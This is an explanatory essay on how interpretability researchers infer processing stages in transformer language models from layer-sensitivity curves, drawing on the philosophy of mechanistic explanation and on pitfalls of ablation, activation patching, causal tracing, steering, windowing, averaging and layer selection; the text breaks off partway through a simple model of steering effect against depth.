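# Inferring processing stages from the shape of layer-sensitivity curves

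## Layers, stages and the mechanist idea of localization

A transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models, is a stack of identically designed layers. A small model may have a dozen layers and a large one more than a hundred. Text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through the layers in order, and the model then outputs probabilities for the next token. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks produce their outputs, often interfere with a model one layer at a time and measure how much the output changes. They plot this change against depth and infer processing stages from the curve. For example, they may conclude that the model identifies the subject of a sentence in one group of layers, retrieves a fact about it in a later group, and selects an answer near the final layer.

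Whether the curve supports such a reading depends partly on how a transformer passes information from layer to layer. It also depends on what it takes to show that a part of a system performs an operation, a question physiologists and neuroscientists faced long before language models existed.

### What a layer adds

At each token position the model maintains a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A layer has two sublayers that act on it. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Leaving aside some rescaling of inputs, the update is

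$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention output and $m_\ell$ is the MLP output. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The term $h_\ell$, which crosses to the next layer unchanged, is the skip connection. Over a model of $L$ layers the updates accumulate:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

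The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final state, which is the input token's vector plus everything the layers have added to it.

In a network without skip connections, each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so every layer is a bottleneck. In a transformer, layer 20 can directly read what layer 3 wrote if the layers in between have left it unchanged, and layers 9, 14 and 22 can share a task as easily as three adjacent layers can. "Layer 14 retrieves the fact" therefore means that the fact comes from the increment $a_{14} + m_{14}$ and was not already in the sum that reached layer 14, and that no other layer supplies it to a comparable degree. This is a substantive claim because the architecture doesn't guarantee either condition.

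The terms of the sum depend on one another, because each layer computes its addition from the stream it receives. A change at layer 5 alters what every later layer adds. The formula can therefore also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that the layers make independent contributions that can be weighed separately.

### The curve and its three shapes

A layer-sensitivity curve plots how much an intervention changes a model's output against the layer where the researcher intervenes. For example, a hypothetical 32-layer model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If intervening at layer 14 lowers that probability to 0.3, the curve has a height of 0.6 at that layer. The researcher repeats this at every layer and averages the results over many prompts. The intervention may remove what one layer adds, replace the whole residual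 stream at that depth, or push the stream in a chosen direction, and the height means something different in each case.

Three shapes recur in discussions of such curves. A curve with a sharp peak might stay near zero until layer 12, rise steeply at layers 13 to 15 and return to near zero by layer 17. One with a broad plateau might climb over the first eight layers, stay roughly level until about layer 24 and then decline. A two-peaked curve might have one peak around layer 6 and another around layer 22, with a dip between them. It is tempting to read the sharp peak as the location of the operation, the plateau as computation distributed over many layers, and the two peaks as two stages in sequence. All three readings depend on the assumption that the curve shows which layers do which part of the model's work.

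### Decomposition and localization as heuristics

The fullest treatment of this kind of inference comes from the philosophy of biology. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) studies how scientists came to explain systems such as fermenting yeast and the brain. For them, a mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by what its parts do and how they interact. Scientists arrive at one through decomposition, which divides the system into parts or its activity into operations, and localization, which assigns each operation to the part that performs it.

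Bechtel and Richardson regard decomposition and localization as heuristics, which make an unmanageable search manageable by assuming something about the answer. Decomposition assumes that a few operations produce the behaviour and interact little, so that investigators can begin by treating the interactions as additive or linear. It fails systematically on systems that violate this assumption. Investigators seldom know beforehand whether a system does, so they decompose it anyway and check how closely the result reproduces the system's behaviour. Bechtel and Richardson remark that investigators often learn more from a failure than from a success. This kind of failure is possible in layer-by-layer experiments too. Plotting effect against layer divides the model into layers from the start, and it will produce a curve with some shape even if layers are the wrong parts.

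Their account of localization is also more permissive than the word suggests. A single functional unit may be scattered through the system, and an investigator may have good evidence that something performs an operation before she can locate it. A processing stage must meet stricter conditions. It is a bounded, contiguous range of layers that performs an identifiable operation on which later layers depend. If six attention heads in layers 5, 11 and 23 jointly retrieve a fact, one can localize the retrieval to those heads, but they do not form a retrieval stage because their layers are not contiguous.

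Research programmes tend to adopt increasingly complicated versions of localization. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates this with research on language in the brain. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This is direct localization, which assigns one activity to one part. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different areas working in a linear sequence, which is complex localization. Later investigators often also find feedback, which makes the system what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. The organization of the whole then helps determine what each part does, so studying a part in isolation may mislead.

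A transformer fits this last category awkwardly. During a single pass, layer 20 cannot influence layer 10, so the network has no ordinary feedback. But training adjusts all the layers together, and what one layer does may make sense only in light of what the others do. Bechtel and Richardson quote the biologist Richard Levins on systems whose subsystems evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". The same may be true of a transformer's layers.

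Dense wiring alone does not rule out localization. Bechtel's example is Felleman and van Essen's model of the macaque visual system, which has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Different regions still appear to process different things, such as colour, shape or movement. Components in such a system have only "first-order independence", meaning that one can say what each contributes while granting that the others modulate it. Some philosophers think even this requirement is too strong. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition.

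### Near-decomposability

For these heuristics to succeed, a system would have to be what Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called nearly decomposable, an idea that Bechtel and Richardson build on. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough.

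He also expressed the idea as a matrix. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of difference in temperature. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$. In a similar matrix for layers, each entry would measure how strongly a later layer depends on an earlier layer's output. Half of this matrix is empty because later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Stages would appear as blocks in the other half, with, for example, strong dependence among layers 12 to 16 and weaker or simpler dependence across the edges of that block. This defines a boundary without relying on the shape of a curve, though it leaves open how to measure the entries.

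There are reasons to doubt that a transformer must have this structure. Simon noted that in most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly are close together in space. Nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions because they allow very specific, strong interactions at great distances. The residual stream similarly allows such interactions between distant layers, so closeness in depth is a poor guide to which layers work together. *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* gives a related condition drawn from biology, that decomposition succeeds where a system has differentiated parts and the local relations among them matter.

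Simon's explanation of why nearly decomposable systems are common in nature does not obviously apply to transformers either. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each. One assembles stable units of ten parts and then combines them. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred as each part goes in, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon argues that evolution likewise favours whatever it can assemble from stable pieces. Training, however, adjusts the weights of every layer at every step instead of assembling a transformer from finished pieces. Learning can still produce a division of labour. Bechtel cites a 1991 system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto in which separate small networks learned to specialize, one in the location of a letter and another in its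 identity, without anyone assigning the tasks. But its designers had supplied the separate networks and a gate to choose between them, and a residual stream provides neither.

### From brains to networks

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), explicitly applies the mechanist frame to neural networks, with neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns as candidate components. He distinguishes structural decomposition, which in a physical mechanism uses properties such as size and shape, from functional decomposition, which identifies parts by what they contribute. The two start as separate hypotheses, and a complete explanation has to fit them together. In these terms, a layer is a structural part, defined by an engineer before training, while a stage is a functional part. Inferring stages from a layer axis therefore assumes that functional boundaries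 fall on structural ones.

Rabiza adds a further step, recomposition, which means rebuilding the mechanism from its supposed parts to see whether it works. His best case is a study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They grouped the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and traced how edge-like filters feed early line detectors, which feed lines and early curves, which feed curves. Then they set the weights of a blank network by hand to match their account, and its curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did. This is far stronger support for decomposition than any profile of effects by depth. But the case was favourable, because they worked at the level of neurons and their connections, on one visual feature, in a network with no residual stream.

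Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are more doubtful that networks come with ready-made parts. They observe that obvious structural components, such as neurons, parameters and attention heads, often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, and they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Different decompositions may suit different aims, such as controlling outputs or understanding generalization. But not every convenient range of layers counts as a stage, because Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A proposed stage that yields no predictions beyond the curve that suggested it does poorly on all three.

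### Three rival pictures of depth

Someone interpreting a layer-sensitivity curve is choosing, usually implicitly, among three hypotheses about how a transformer uses its depth. Under the discrete-stages hypothesis, contiguous blocks of layers perform different operations in sequence, each passing its result to the next. Under the gradual-refinement hypothesis, every layer makes a modest correction to a running estimate of the answer, so layers 10 and 20 do the same kind of work. Under the overlapping-operations hypothesis, the model performs distinct operations, but each uses components in scattered layers, and several are under way at any given depth.

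| Hypothesis | Distinct operations? | Boundaries in depth? | Dependence between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete stages | Yes | Yes | Strong within blocks, weaker or simpler across their edges |
| Gradual refinement | No | No | Each layer depends on the accumulated sum, with no blocks |
| Overlapping operations | Yes | No | Strong links between particular layers, often far apart |

Gradual refinement and overlapping operations are both forms of distributed computation, and people often confuse them, but they call for different explanations. If operations overlap, researchers could still localize each one to a set of heads and MLPs with enough work. If every layer merely refines, there is little to localize, and it would be more useful to describe the quantity that the layers jointly improve. A real model may also have something like a stage in its first few layers and gradual refinement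 in later ones. Which hypothesis holds also depends on the task, since a model might recall capitals in a compact block of layers but do arithmetic throughout the stack.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose that the Eiffel Tower curve has a sharp peak at layer 14. A researcher who reports it might mean any of the following:

1. The output is sensitive here. Interfering with the model at layer 14 changes the probability of "Paris".
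2. The model needs this layer. Without what layer 14 adds, it no longer produces "Paris".
3. This layer performs this operation. Layer 14 retrieves the city in which the tower stands.
4. These layers form a bounded stage. Layers 12 to 16 together carry out the retrieval, which begins and ends there, and later layers depend on the result.

The curve establishes sensitivity, but only to the intervention that produced it. Stimulating or disabling a part alters the normal operation of the system, and Bechtel and Richardson warn that the technique itself may then create the effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the dependence of results on measurement the starting point of their five principles for inferring mechanisms. They cite evidence that the results of activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of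 a model into another, vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose.

Sensitivity at layer 14 does not show that the model needs layer 14. If the researcher replaced the whole stream at that depth, she also replaced everything that layers 0 to 13 had written, and the large effect may be due to a contribution from layer 9 that was still in the stream. To show need, she has to remove only what layer 14 itself adds. A null result is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues point to self-repair, in which later components can partly make up for the loss after researchers remove (ablate) an attention head's output, to an extent that differs from input to input. So a layer may perform an operation that the model could do without. The four claims require progressively more evidence, but not every claim implies the one before it.

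Knowing that a model needs a layer is different from knowing what the layer does. Hu and colleagues draw this distinction in terms of causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it contributes, and the same effect is usually compatible with several accounts of that operation. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. Removing a certain resistor from a radio makes the radio hum, yet it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. The radio is sensitive to the resistor and needs it to play without humming, but an investigator who knew only those facts would get its function wrong. Hu and colleagues add a case from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region of the brain, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent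 damage to the same region the birds soon recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect did not show what the region itself does.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation, then deriving where and when its effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. In the Eiffel Tower example, layer 14 might retrieve the city, or layer 9 might retrieve it and layer 14 amplify it. Removing layer 14's addition lowers the probability of "Paris" in both cases, but removing layer 9's addition can distinguish them. Layer 14 should then stop writing the city if it only amplifies, but should still write it if it retrieves the city itself, provided that the stream still identifies the tower.

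Training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the city from the stream at layer 14, would not be a substitute, because information can be present without playing any part in the behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an image's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the image.

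The philosopher Carl Craver, whose *Explaining the Brain* (2007) is the source of Rabiza's diagram of a mechanism, set two requirements for counting a part as a component of a mechanism. Altering the part must alter the behaviour of the whole, and producing or stopping the behaviour must alter what the part does. A layer-sensitivity curve tests only the first. Testing the second would require changing what the model is doing, for instance by giving it a sentence that calls for no geographical fact, and seeing whether layer 14's contribution changes as it should if that layer retrieves such facts.

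A bounded stage requires an organization among the layers' roles as well as a role for each layer. Hu and colleagues treat that organization as a separate inference with its own evidence. Their example is a region of the mouse cortex, present in both hemispheres, whose activity before a movement predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced the region on one side, the activity there was pushed off course but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either hemisphere could sustain the plan for the movement, and the link between them let one restore the other. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed this arrangement, which the experimenters found by comparing the effects of silencing one side and both sides while measuring an intermediate quantity as well as the final behaviour.

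The claim that layers 12 to 16 form a stage is about how those layers depend on one another and how other layers depend on them, so it concerns pairs and groups of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, but its layer-sensitivity curve contains only 32 numbers, one per layer.

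## How a layer-sensitivity curve is measured

Each of the 32 numbers in the Eiffel Tower curve comes from a separate experiment. Before running any of them, the researcher must choose what to change at each layer, what to replace it with, how to score the output, and how many layers and prompts to combine. Different choices can produce curves of different shapes, even for the same fact in the same model. Most layer-sensitivity curves come from ablation, activation patching or steering.

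### Layer ablation

Write $u_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. In a layer ablation, the researcher runs the model on the prompt and records a score $M$, such as the probability of "Paris". Then she runs it again, and at layer 14 she discards $u_{14}$ and puts a replacement $r_{14}$ in its place. Layers 15 to 31 compute as usual from the altered stream. The height of the curve at layer $\ell$ is the loss in score:

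$$E_\ell = M_{\text{clean}} - M(u_\ell \to r_\ell)$$

Measuring the curve for 32 layers and 100 prompts takes 3,200 altered runs and 100 unaltered ones. Because the layers after $\ell$ run on the altered stream, $E_\ell$ includes their responses to the alteration, such as self-repair.

The choice of replacement can determine whether the curve has a peak. Zero ablation sets $r_\ell$ to zero, so the stream passes on as if the layer did not exist. Mean ablation sets $r_\ell$ to the layer's average output over a set of reference prompts. Suppose that layer 3 adds nearly the same large vector for every text, and that later layers work badly without it. Zero ablation removes the vector and ruins the output, so the curve peaks at layer 3. Mean ablation keeps the vector, so the peak vanishes. Both results are correct, but only the mean-ablation result is evidence about whether layer 3 handles anything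 specific to the Eiffel Tower.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching compares two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt without the key information, such as "The Colosseum is in".
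3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored clean value.

If the patched run brings back "Paris", the restored activation carried something that matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda's preferred score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number the model assigns to a token before it converts all such numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference $LD$ here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They normalize the effect by the total damage that the corruption did:

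$$E_\ell = \frac{LD_{\text{patched},\ell} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and a value of 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the researcher corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of changing its words. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens, run the model up to layer $\ell$, overwrite the state at token $t$ with its clean value $v_{(t,\ell)}$, and let the remaining layers finish. With $s$ for the subject, $r$ for the relation and $o$ for the true answer, their fractional tracing effect is

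$$\frac{p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)}$$

In one of their examples, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the Space Needle's location, and noise cuts this to 0.001. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399 divided by 0.922, or about 0.43. The procedure gives one number for each token at each layer, and Hase and colleagues take the largest value at each layer to get a single curve.

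Normalizing makes prompts comparable, but it can distort the average. If the noise lowers the model's score on a prompt only from 0.50 to 0.48, the denominator is 0.02, and a trivial change of 0.01 counts as an effect of 0.5. A few such prompts can change the shape of the whole curve, so researchers should drop them or report them separately.

Researchers can restore clean activations in a corrupted run, or they can copy corrupted activations into a clean run and measure how much the answer degrades. The two directions can produce different curves. Suppose layers 9 and 14 each write the city independently, and either copy is enough. Restoring either layer brings the answer back, so the curve has two peaks. Corrupting only one layer does little because the other still supplies the city, so the curve is flat. If the model needs both contributions, the pattern reverses. Zhang and Nanda tested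 only restoration and left comparing the two directions to future work.

### Steering

In steering, the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at one depth and measures how the output changes. The vector usually comes from the model's own activations, for example the average state on prompts that show some property minus the average on prompts that don't.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steer models that take images as well as text. To get a vector for each of six emotions, they average a model's activations over images or stories of that emotion, subtract the mean over all six, remove directions that also vary among neutral stimuli, and scale the result to length 1. While the model processes a photograph of a face, they add one emotion's vector at every image position.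 Then they measure the change in log-probability for that emotion and the average change for the other five. In Qwen3-VL, the log-probability of the injected emotion rose by 4.96, and that of the other five fell by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length changed either quantity by about 0.3 at most.

Every steering curve should include that control, since a long enough vector in any direction will disturb the output. Even with it, steering shows how later layers respond to a direction, but the model may never write that direction at the steered layer on its own. Xing and colleagues checked this separately by deleting the directions that the six vectors span, which impaired emotion recognition far more than deleting random directions did.

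The researcher must also decide whether to build a new vector at every layer or reuse one. If she builds a vector at layer 20 and injects it at every layer, the effect may be largest near layer 20 simply because nearby layers encode the property in a similar direction. Xing and colleagues inject each vector at the layer they took it from, unless they state otherwise.

### Stream interventions and layer-output interventions

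These methods differ in how much of the network's history they touch. Restoring the output of layer $\ell$ in a corrupted run gives layer $\ell+1$ the state

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell^{\text{corrupted}} + u_\ell^{\text{clean}}$$

whereas restoring the whole stream gives it

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_0^{\text{clean}} + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} u_k^{\text{clean}}$$

If the researcher restores this second state at all token positions, the remaining layers receive the same input as in the clean run and produce the same output. The effect is then 1 at every depth, for every model and task. Stream patching therefore gives an informative curve only when the researcher restores some positions and leaves others corrupted.

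| Intervention | What it changes at layer $\ell$ | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer ablation | The layer's own addition | The answer on this prompt depends on that addition |
| Layer-output patching | The layer's own addition | That addition alone brings back part of a lost answer |
| Stream patching at one position | Everything written at that position so far | Information that settles the answer is there, and later layers still use it |
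| Steering | The whole state, by a shift in one direction | Later layers respond to that direction when it enters here |

A method's name doesn't always identify the kind of intervention. For example, researchers can apply causal tracing to the full stream or to one component of a layer. Hase and colleagues apply it only to MLP outputs, so their curves come from layer-output interventions.

### Corruption and metric

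Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. Gaussian noise scrambles the subject, as in causal tracing, while token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. The curve had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with token replacement. Across window sizes, the maximum was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

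The order reversed when GPT-J completed short arithmetic problems. Token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, and the two methods gave nearly the same result for multiplication. So no fixed correction can convert a noise curve into a replacement curve.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states unlike any that arise on real text, and that this breaks the mechanism under study. They looked for evidence in a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average attention of 0.58 on "Mary". Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names swapped. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier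 heads that direct the name movers recovered the model's preference completely after token replacement (a logit difference of 1.04) but only partly after noise (0.49). They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that noise-based peaks are illusory, but they recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists. They raise the same concern about ablation, which can also give later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

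The researcher also has to decide which words to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", patching identified three of the four heads that direct the name movers but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" instead, it identified all three name movers, in layers 9 and 10, and none of the heads that direct them. The curve would peak later in the second experiment, although the model and the task are the same, because the two corruptions remove different information and patching can only trace information that the corruption removed.

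The choice of score also changes the shape of the curve. As a simplified example, suppose the model chooses between only two answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.002 for "Paris". Restoring layer 12 adds 3 to the logit difference and restoring layer 14 adds 5, so layer 14's effect is 1.7 times as large as layer 12's. The same restorations raise the probability to about 0.05 and 0.27, so on the probability scale layer 14's effect is nearly six times as large and the curve has a sharper peak there.

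Measuring probability also hides layers that work against the answer. Two of the heads in the names task push the model away from the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Since a probability can't go below zero, restoring a harmful head could barely lower it further. They detected both heads with the logit difference but neither with probability. On a layer curve, a layer that suppresses the answer would look inactive if measured by probability but would appear as a dip if measured by logit difference.

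A score that Stolfo and colleagues introduced for arithmetic is an extreme case. It divides the gain in probability by the probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced its extremely pronounced peak and traced much of it to the division. After token replacement, the corrupted run gives the correct sum a tiny probability, so dividing by it greatly enlarges every difference between layers. For a single prompt, the division scales the whole curve by the same factor, but an average over prompts mostly reflects those with the smallest denominators.

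Some features of a curve appear regardless of these choices but have little to do with the task. In GPT-2, the first few layers show large effects in these experiments because the first MLP strongly influences the model's output whatever the prompt is. Zhang and Nanda set that part of the curve aside. Comparing the curve with one from an unrelated task would reveal such features.

### Windows

Restoring a single layer often has a small effect, so researchers commonly restore several adjacent layers together and slide this window along the network. Hase and colleagues use five layers by default and ten in one illustration. With a five-layer window, the value plotted at layer 16 is the effect of restoring layers 14 to 18 together.

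Zhang and Nanda compared restoring all the layers in a window together with restoring them one at a time and summing their effects at each position. If the layers contributed independently, the two results would be equal. Across window sizes, scores and corruption methods, restoring the layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher. With noise as the corruption method and probability as the score, as in the original causal-tracing work, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring a single layer gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

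Restoring a window of layers may produce a higher peak than restoring a single layer for two reasons. The layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone, as one would expect of a stage. Alternatively, restoring the window may prevent its layers from adding corrupted outputs. When the researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still receives a mostly corrupted stream and writes a corrupted output of its own. When she restores layers 14 to 18, none of them can do so. This would produce a higher peak even if the five layers had no common operation.

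Scoring by probability can widen the gap between a window's effect and the sum of its layers' separate effects. In the two-answer example, suppose that layers 14 and 15 each add 3 to the logit difference. Restoring either raises the probability by about 0.045, so the sum is 0.09. Restoring both moves the logit difference from −6 to 0 and the probability to 0.5, an increase more than five times the sum, even though the layers contribute independently to the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found a gap under other scores too, so probability can't account for all of it, but researchers studying interactions between layers should at least compare the window's effect with the sum on the logit scale.

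Windows also change the width of a peak. If only layer 16 matters, every five-layer window centred between layers 14 and 18 contains it, so the curve has a flat top five layers wide with steep edges. This looks like a distinct group of five layers, but its boundaries come from the window. Windows can also make a peak too narrow. If the answer returns only when layers 14 and 18 are both clean, only the window centred on layer 16 contains both, so the curve peaks at a layer that may contribute nothing. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

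### Strength

A steering vector's effect depends on its length relative to the state that receives it. The length, or norm, of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, because each layer adds to it. For example, a vector of length 8 would be 20% as long as an early-layer state of norm 40, but 8% as long as a late-layer state of norm 100. Using the same vector length at both layers would then make the curve decline with depth, even if all layers responded equally to vectors of the same relative length.

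Xing and colleagues correct for this by scaling the vector to the average norm at each layer:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,\bar\rho_\ell\, v$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector, $\bar\rho_\ell$ is the mean norm of the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $s$ is the perturbation strength. At every layer, $s = 0.5$ gives a perturbation half as long as that layer's mean norm.

This removes the simple dilution, but the ranking of layers still depends on $s$. In Qwen3-VL, an injection at $s = 0.1$ raised the log-probability of the target emotion by 1.66 and one at $s = 0.5$ raised it by 4.96, so five times the strength gave three times the effect. The effect may level off at different rates in different layers. For example, if layer 10 gives effects of 2 and 5 at these two strengths and layer 20 gives 1.5 and 6, the curve peaks at layer 10 at the lower strength and at layer 20 at the higher one. A sweep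 at one strength therefore can't rank the layers in general, and the researcher has to repeat it at several strengths to see whether the peak moves.

The norm may also be a poor basis for scaling the vector. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that in one of the 12 pretrained language models they examined, Gemma-3-4B, the states share a large component along one direction regardless of the input. This component increases the norm without distinguishing one prompt from another. Adding a vector with a tenth of the norm is therefore a much larger change, relative to the differences between prompts, than it would be in a model without such a component. If the component's share of the norm changes with depth, scaling by the norm also distorts the curve. One alternative is to scale the vector to how much the states vary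 across prompts at each layer.

### Averaging

Published curves usually average over many prompts, and the average can have a shape that no single prompt has. If 100 prompts each have an effect of 1 at exactly one layer and zero elsewhere, and those layers are spread evenly over layers 10 to 19, then ten prompts peak at each layer and the average is a plateau of 0.1 across the ten layers. A model in which every prompt has an effect of 0.1 at each of these layers would produce the same average, though no prompt would depend much on any one layer. The individual curves distinguish the two cases, because their maximum is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

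Earlier work averaged causal-tracing results and identified early-to-middle layers as where GPT-J stores facts, and methods for editing facts in the model alter layers 4 to 9. When Hase and colleagues located 652 facts one by one, many fell outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. Averaging had hidden this wide spread, though part of it may be chance, since the peak of a single noisy curve can land on the wrong layer. Repeating the tracing with fresh noise for each fact would show how much of the spread is stable.

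Averaging over models blurs curves in the same way. Researchers often plot several models on a common axis of normalized depth, the layer number divided by the index of the last layer. In Yan and colleagues' 12 models, the layer whose states best fit a small set of task directions ranged from 41% to 71% of the way through the network. This measures representation rather than an intervention's effect, but averaging sensitivity curves whose peaks varied this much would also produce a broad hump, even if each model's curve had a narrow one.

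### Selection

Researchers often use the same data to choose the layer with the largest effect and to report the effect there, which overstates it. Suppose a model has 28 layers, each with a true effect of 0.20, and each layer's measurement has an independent, normally distributed error, with a standard error of 0.03. The largest of 28 such errors is on average about two standard errors above zero, so the highest layer will typically show about 0.26 and the lowest about 0.14, and the curve will seem to have a peak where the model has none. In practice, researchers test all layers on the same prompts, so part of the error raises or lowers the whole curve. Only the rest can create a false peak, so the bias is smaller than two standard errors of a single layer.

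The remedy is to choose the layer using one set of prompts and measure the effect at that layer using another. In the example, the expected effect then falls back to 0.20. The same applies to a band of layers, where the problem is greater because the researcher can adjust both ends.

Yan and colleagues carried out such a check on their own work. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each produced by a hidden task that the model has to infer. In one experiment each sequence consists of rolls of one biased die, and in another each comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Three major tasks made up 90% of the training data. The states for these tasks differ along a few directions, and the intervention subtracts the stream's component along them:

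$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma P h$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. With $\gamma = 1$ this would delete the component. Yan and colleagues used 1.5 for the dice and 2.5 for the Markov chains, which reverses the component instead of merely removing it. They express the damage as a percentage of the benefit that the model gains from seeing the context, so a value above 100% means that the model predicts worse than if it had gained nothing from the context.

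They had chosen their band of layers partly from the layer-by-layer results of the intervention itself. To check the effect of this choice, they kept the published bands, layers 1 to 4 for the dice and 2 to 4 for the Markov chains, and repeated the experiment on data redrawn under three new random seeds. Damage on the major tasks was 177.0% for the dice (standard deviation 8.2 across seeds), compared with the published 211.1%. For the Markov chains it was 129.7% (standard deviation 23.1), compared with 132.0%. The dice figure fell by about four standard deviations, as would be expected if selection had inflated the published result, but three seeds are too few to separate selection from ordinary variation. In every seed the intervention still harmed the major tasks while largely sparing new ones, which was the main claim. They did not report a rerun of their third experiment, on linear regression.

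The rerun supports the size of the effect inside the band but gives little evidence about the band's edges. In the dice experiment, the damage to the major tasks rises with depth, from about 113% at layer 0 to about 362% at layer 5, the last layer. Both layers lie outside the band, including layer 5, where the effect is largest. Yan and colleagues had a reason to leave out layer 5, since other measurements indicate that the last layers re-encode the state for predicting the next symbol, and interventions there no longer affect one kind of task selectively. But the band's average alone does not show whether the curve rises, plateaus or peaks.

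## Why a curve can rise and fall without a stage

A steering curve can rise, peak somewhere in the middle and fall again even in a network where every layer does the same kind of work. This happens when one quantity that the effect depends on grows with depth and another shrinks. Good measurement removes peaks that come from noise, selection or the choice of replacement, but this kind of misleading peak can remain.

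### Availability and remaining computation

Suppose a researcher steers a 32-layer model towards joyful text, building a new vector at every layer from the model's own activations. At layer 1 the residual stream holds little more than each word's identity, so the average difference between joyful and neutral texts is mostly a difference in vocabulary, and adding it to the activations for a new text does little. At layer 30 the difference captures joy much better, but few layers remain to turn it into a choice of words, so steering works best somewhere in between.

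In the simplest formal version, $x$ is normalized depth. Availability, the amount of relevant information in the stream, grows as $x$. Remaining computation, or how much later layers can still do with a change, shrinks as $1-x$. The steering effect is their product:

$$S(x) = x(1-x)$$

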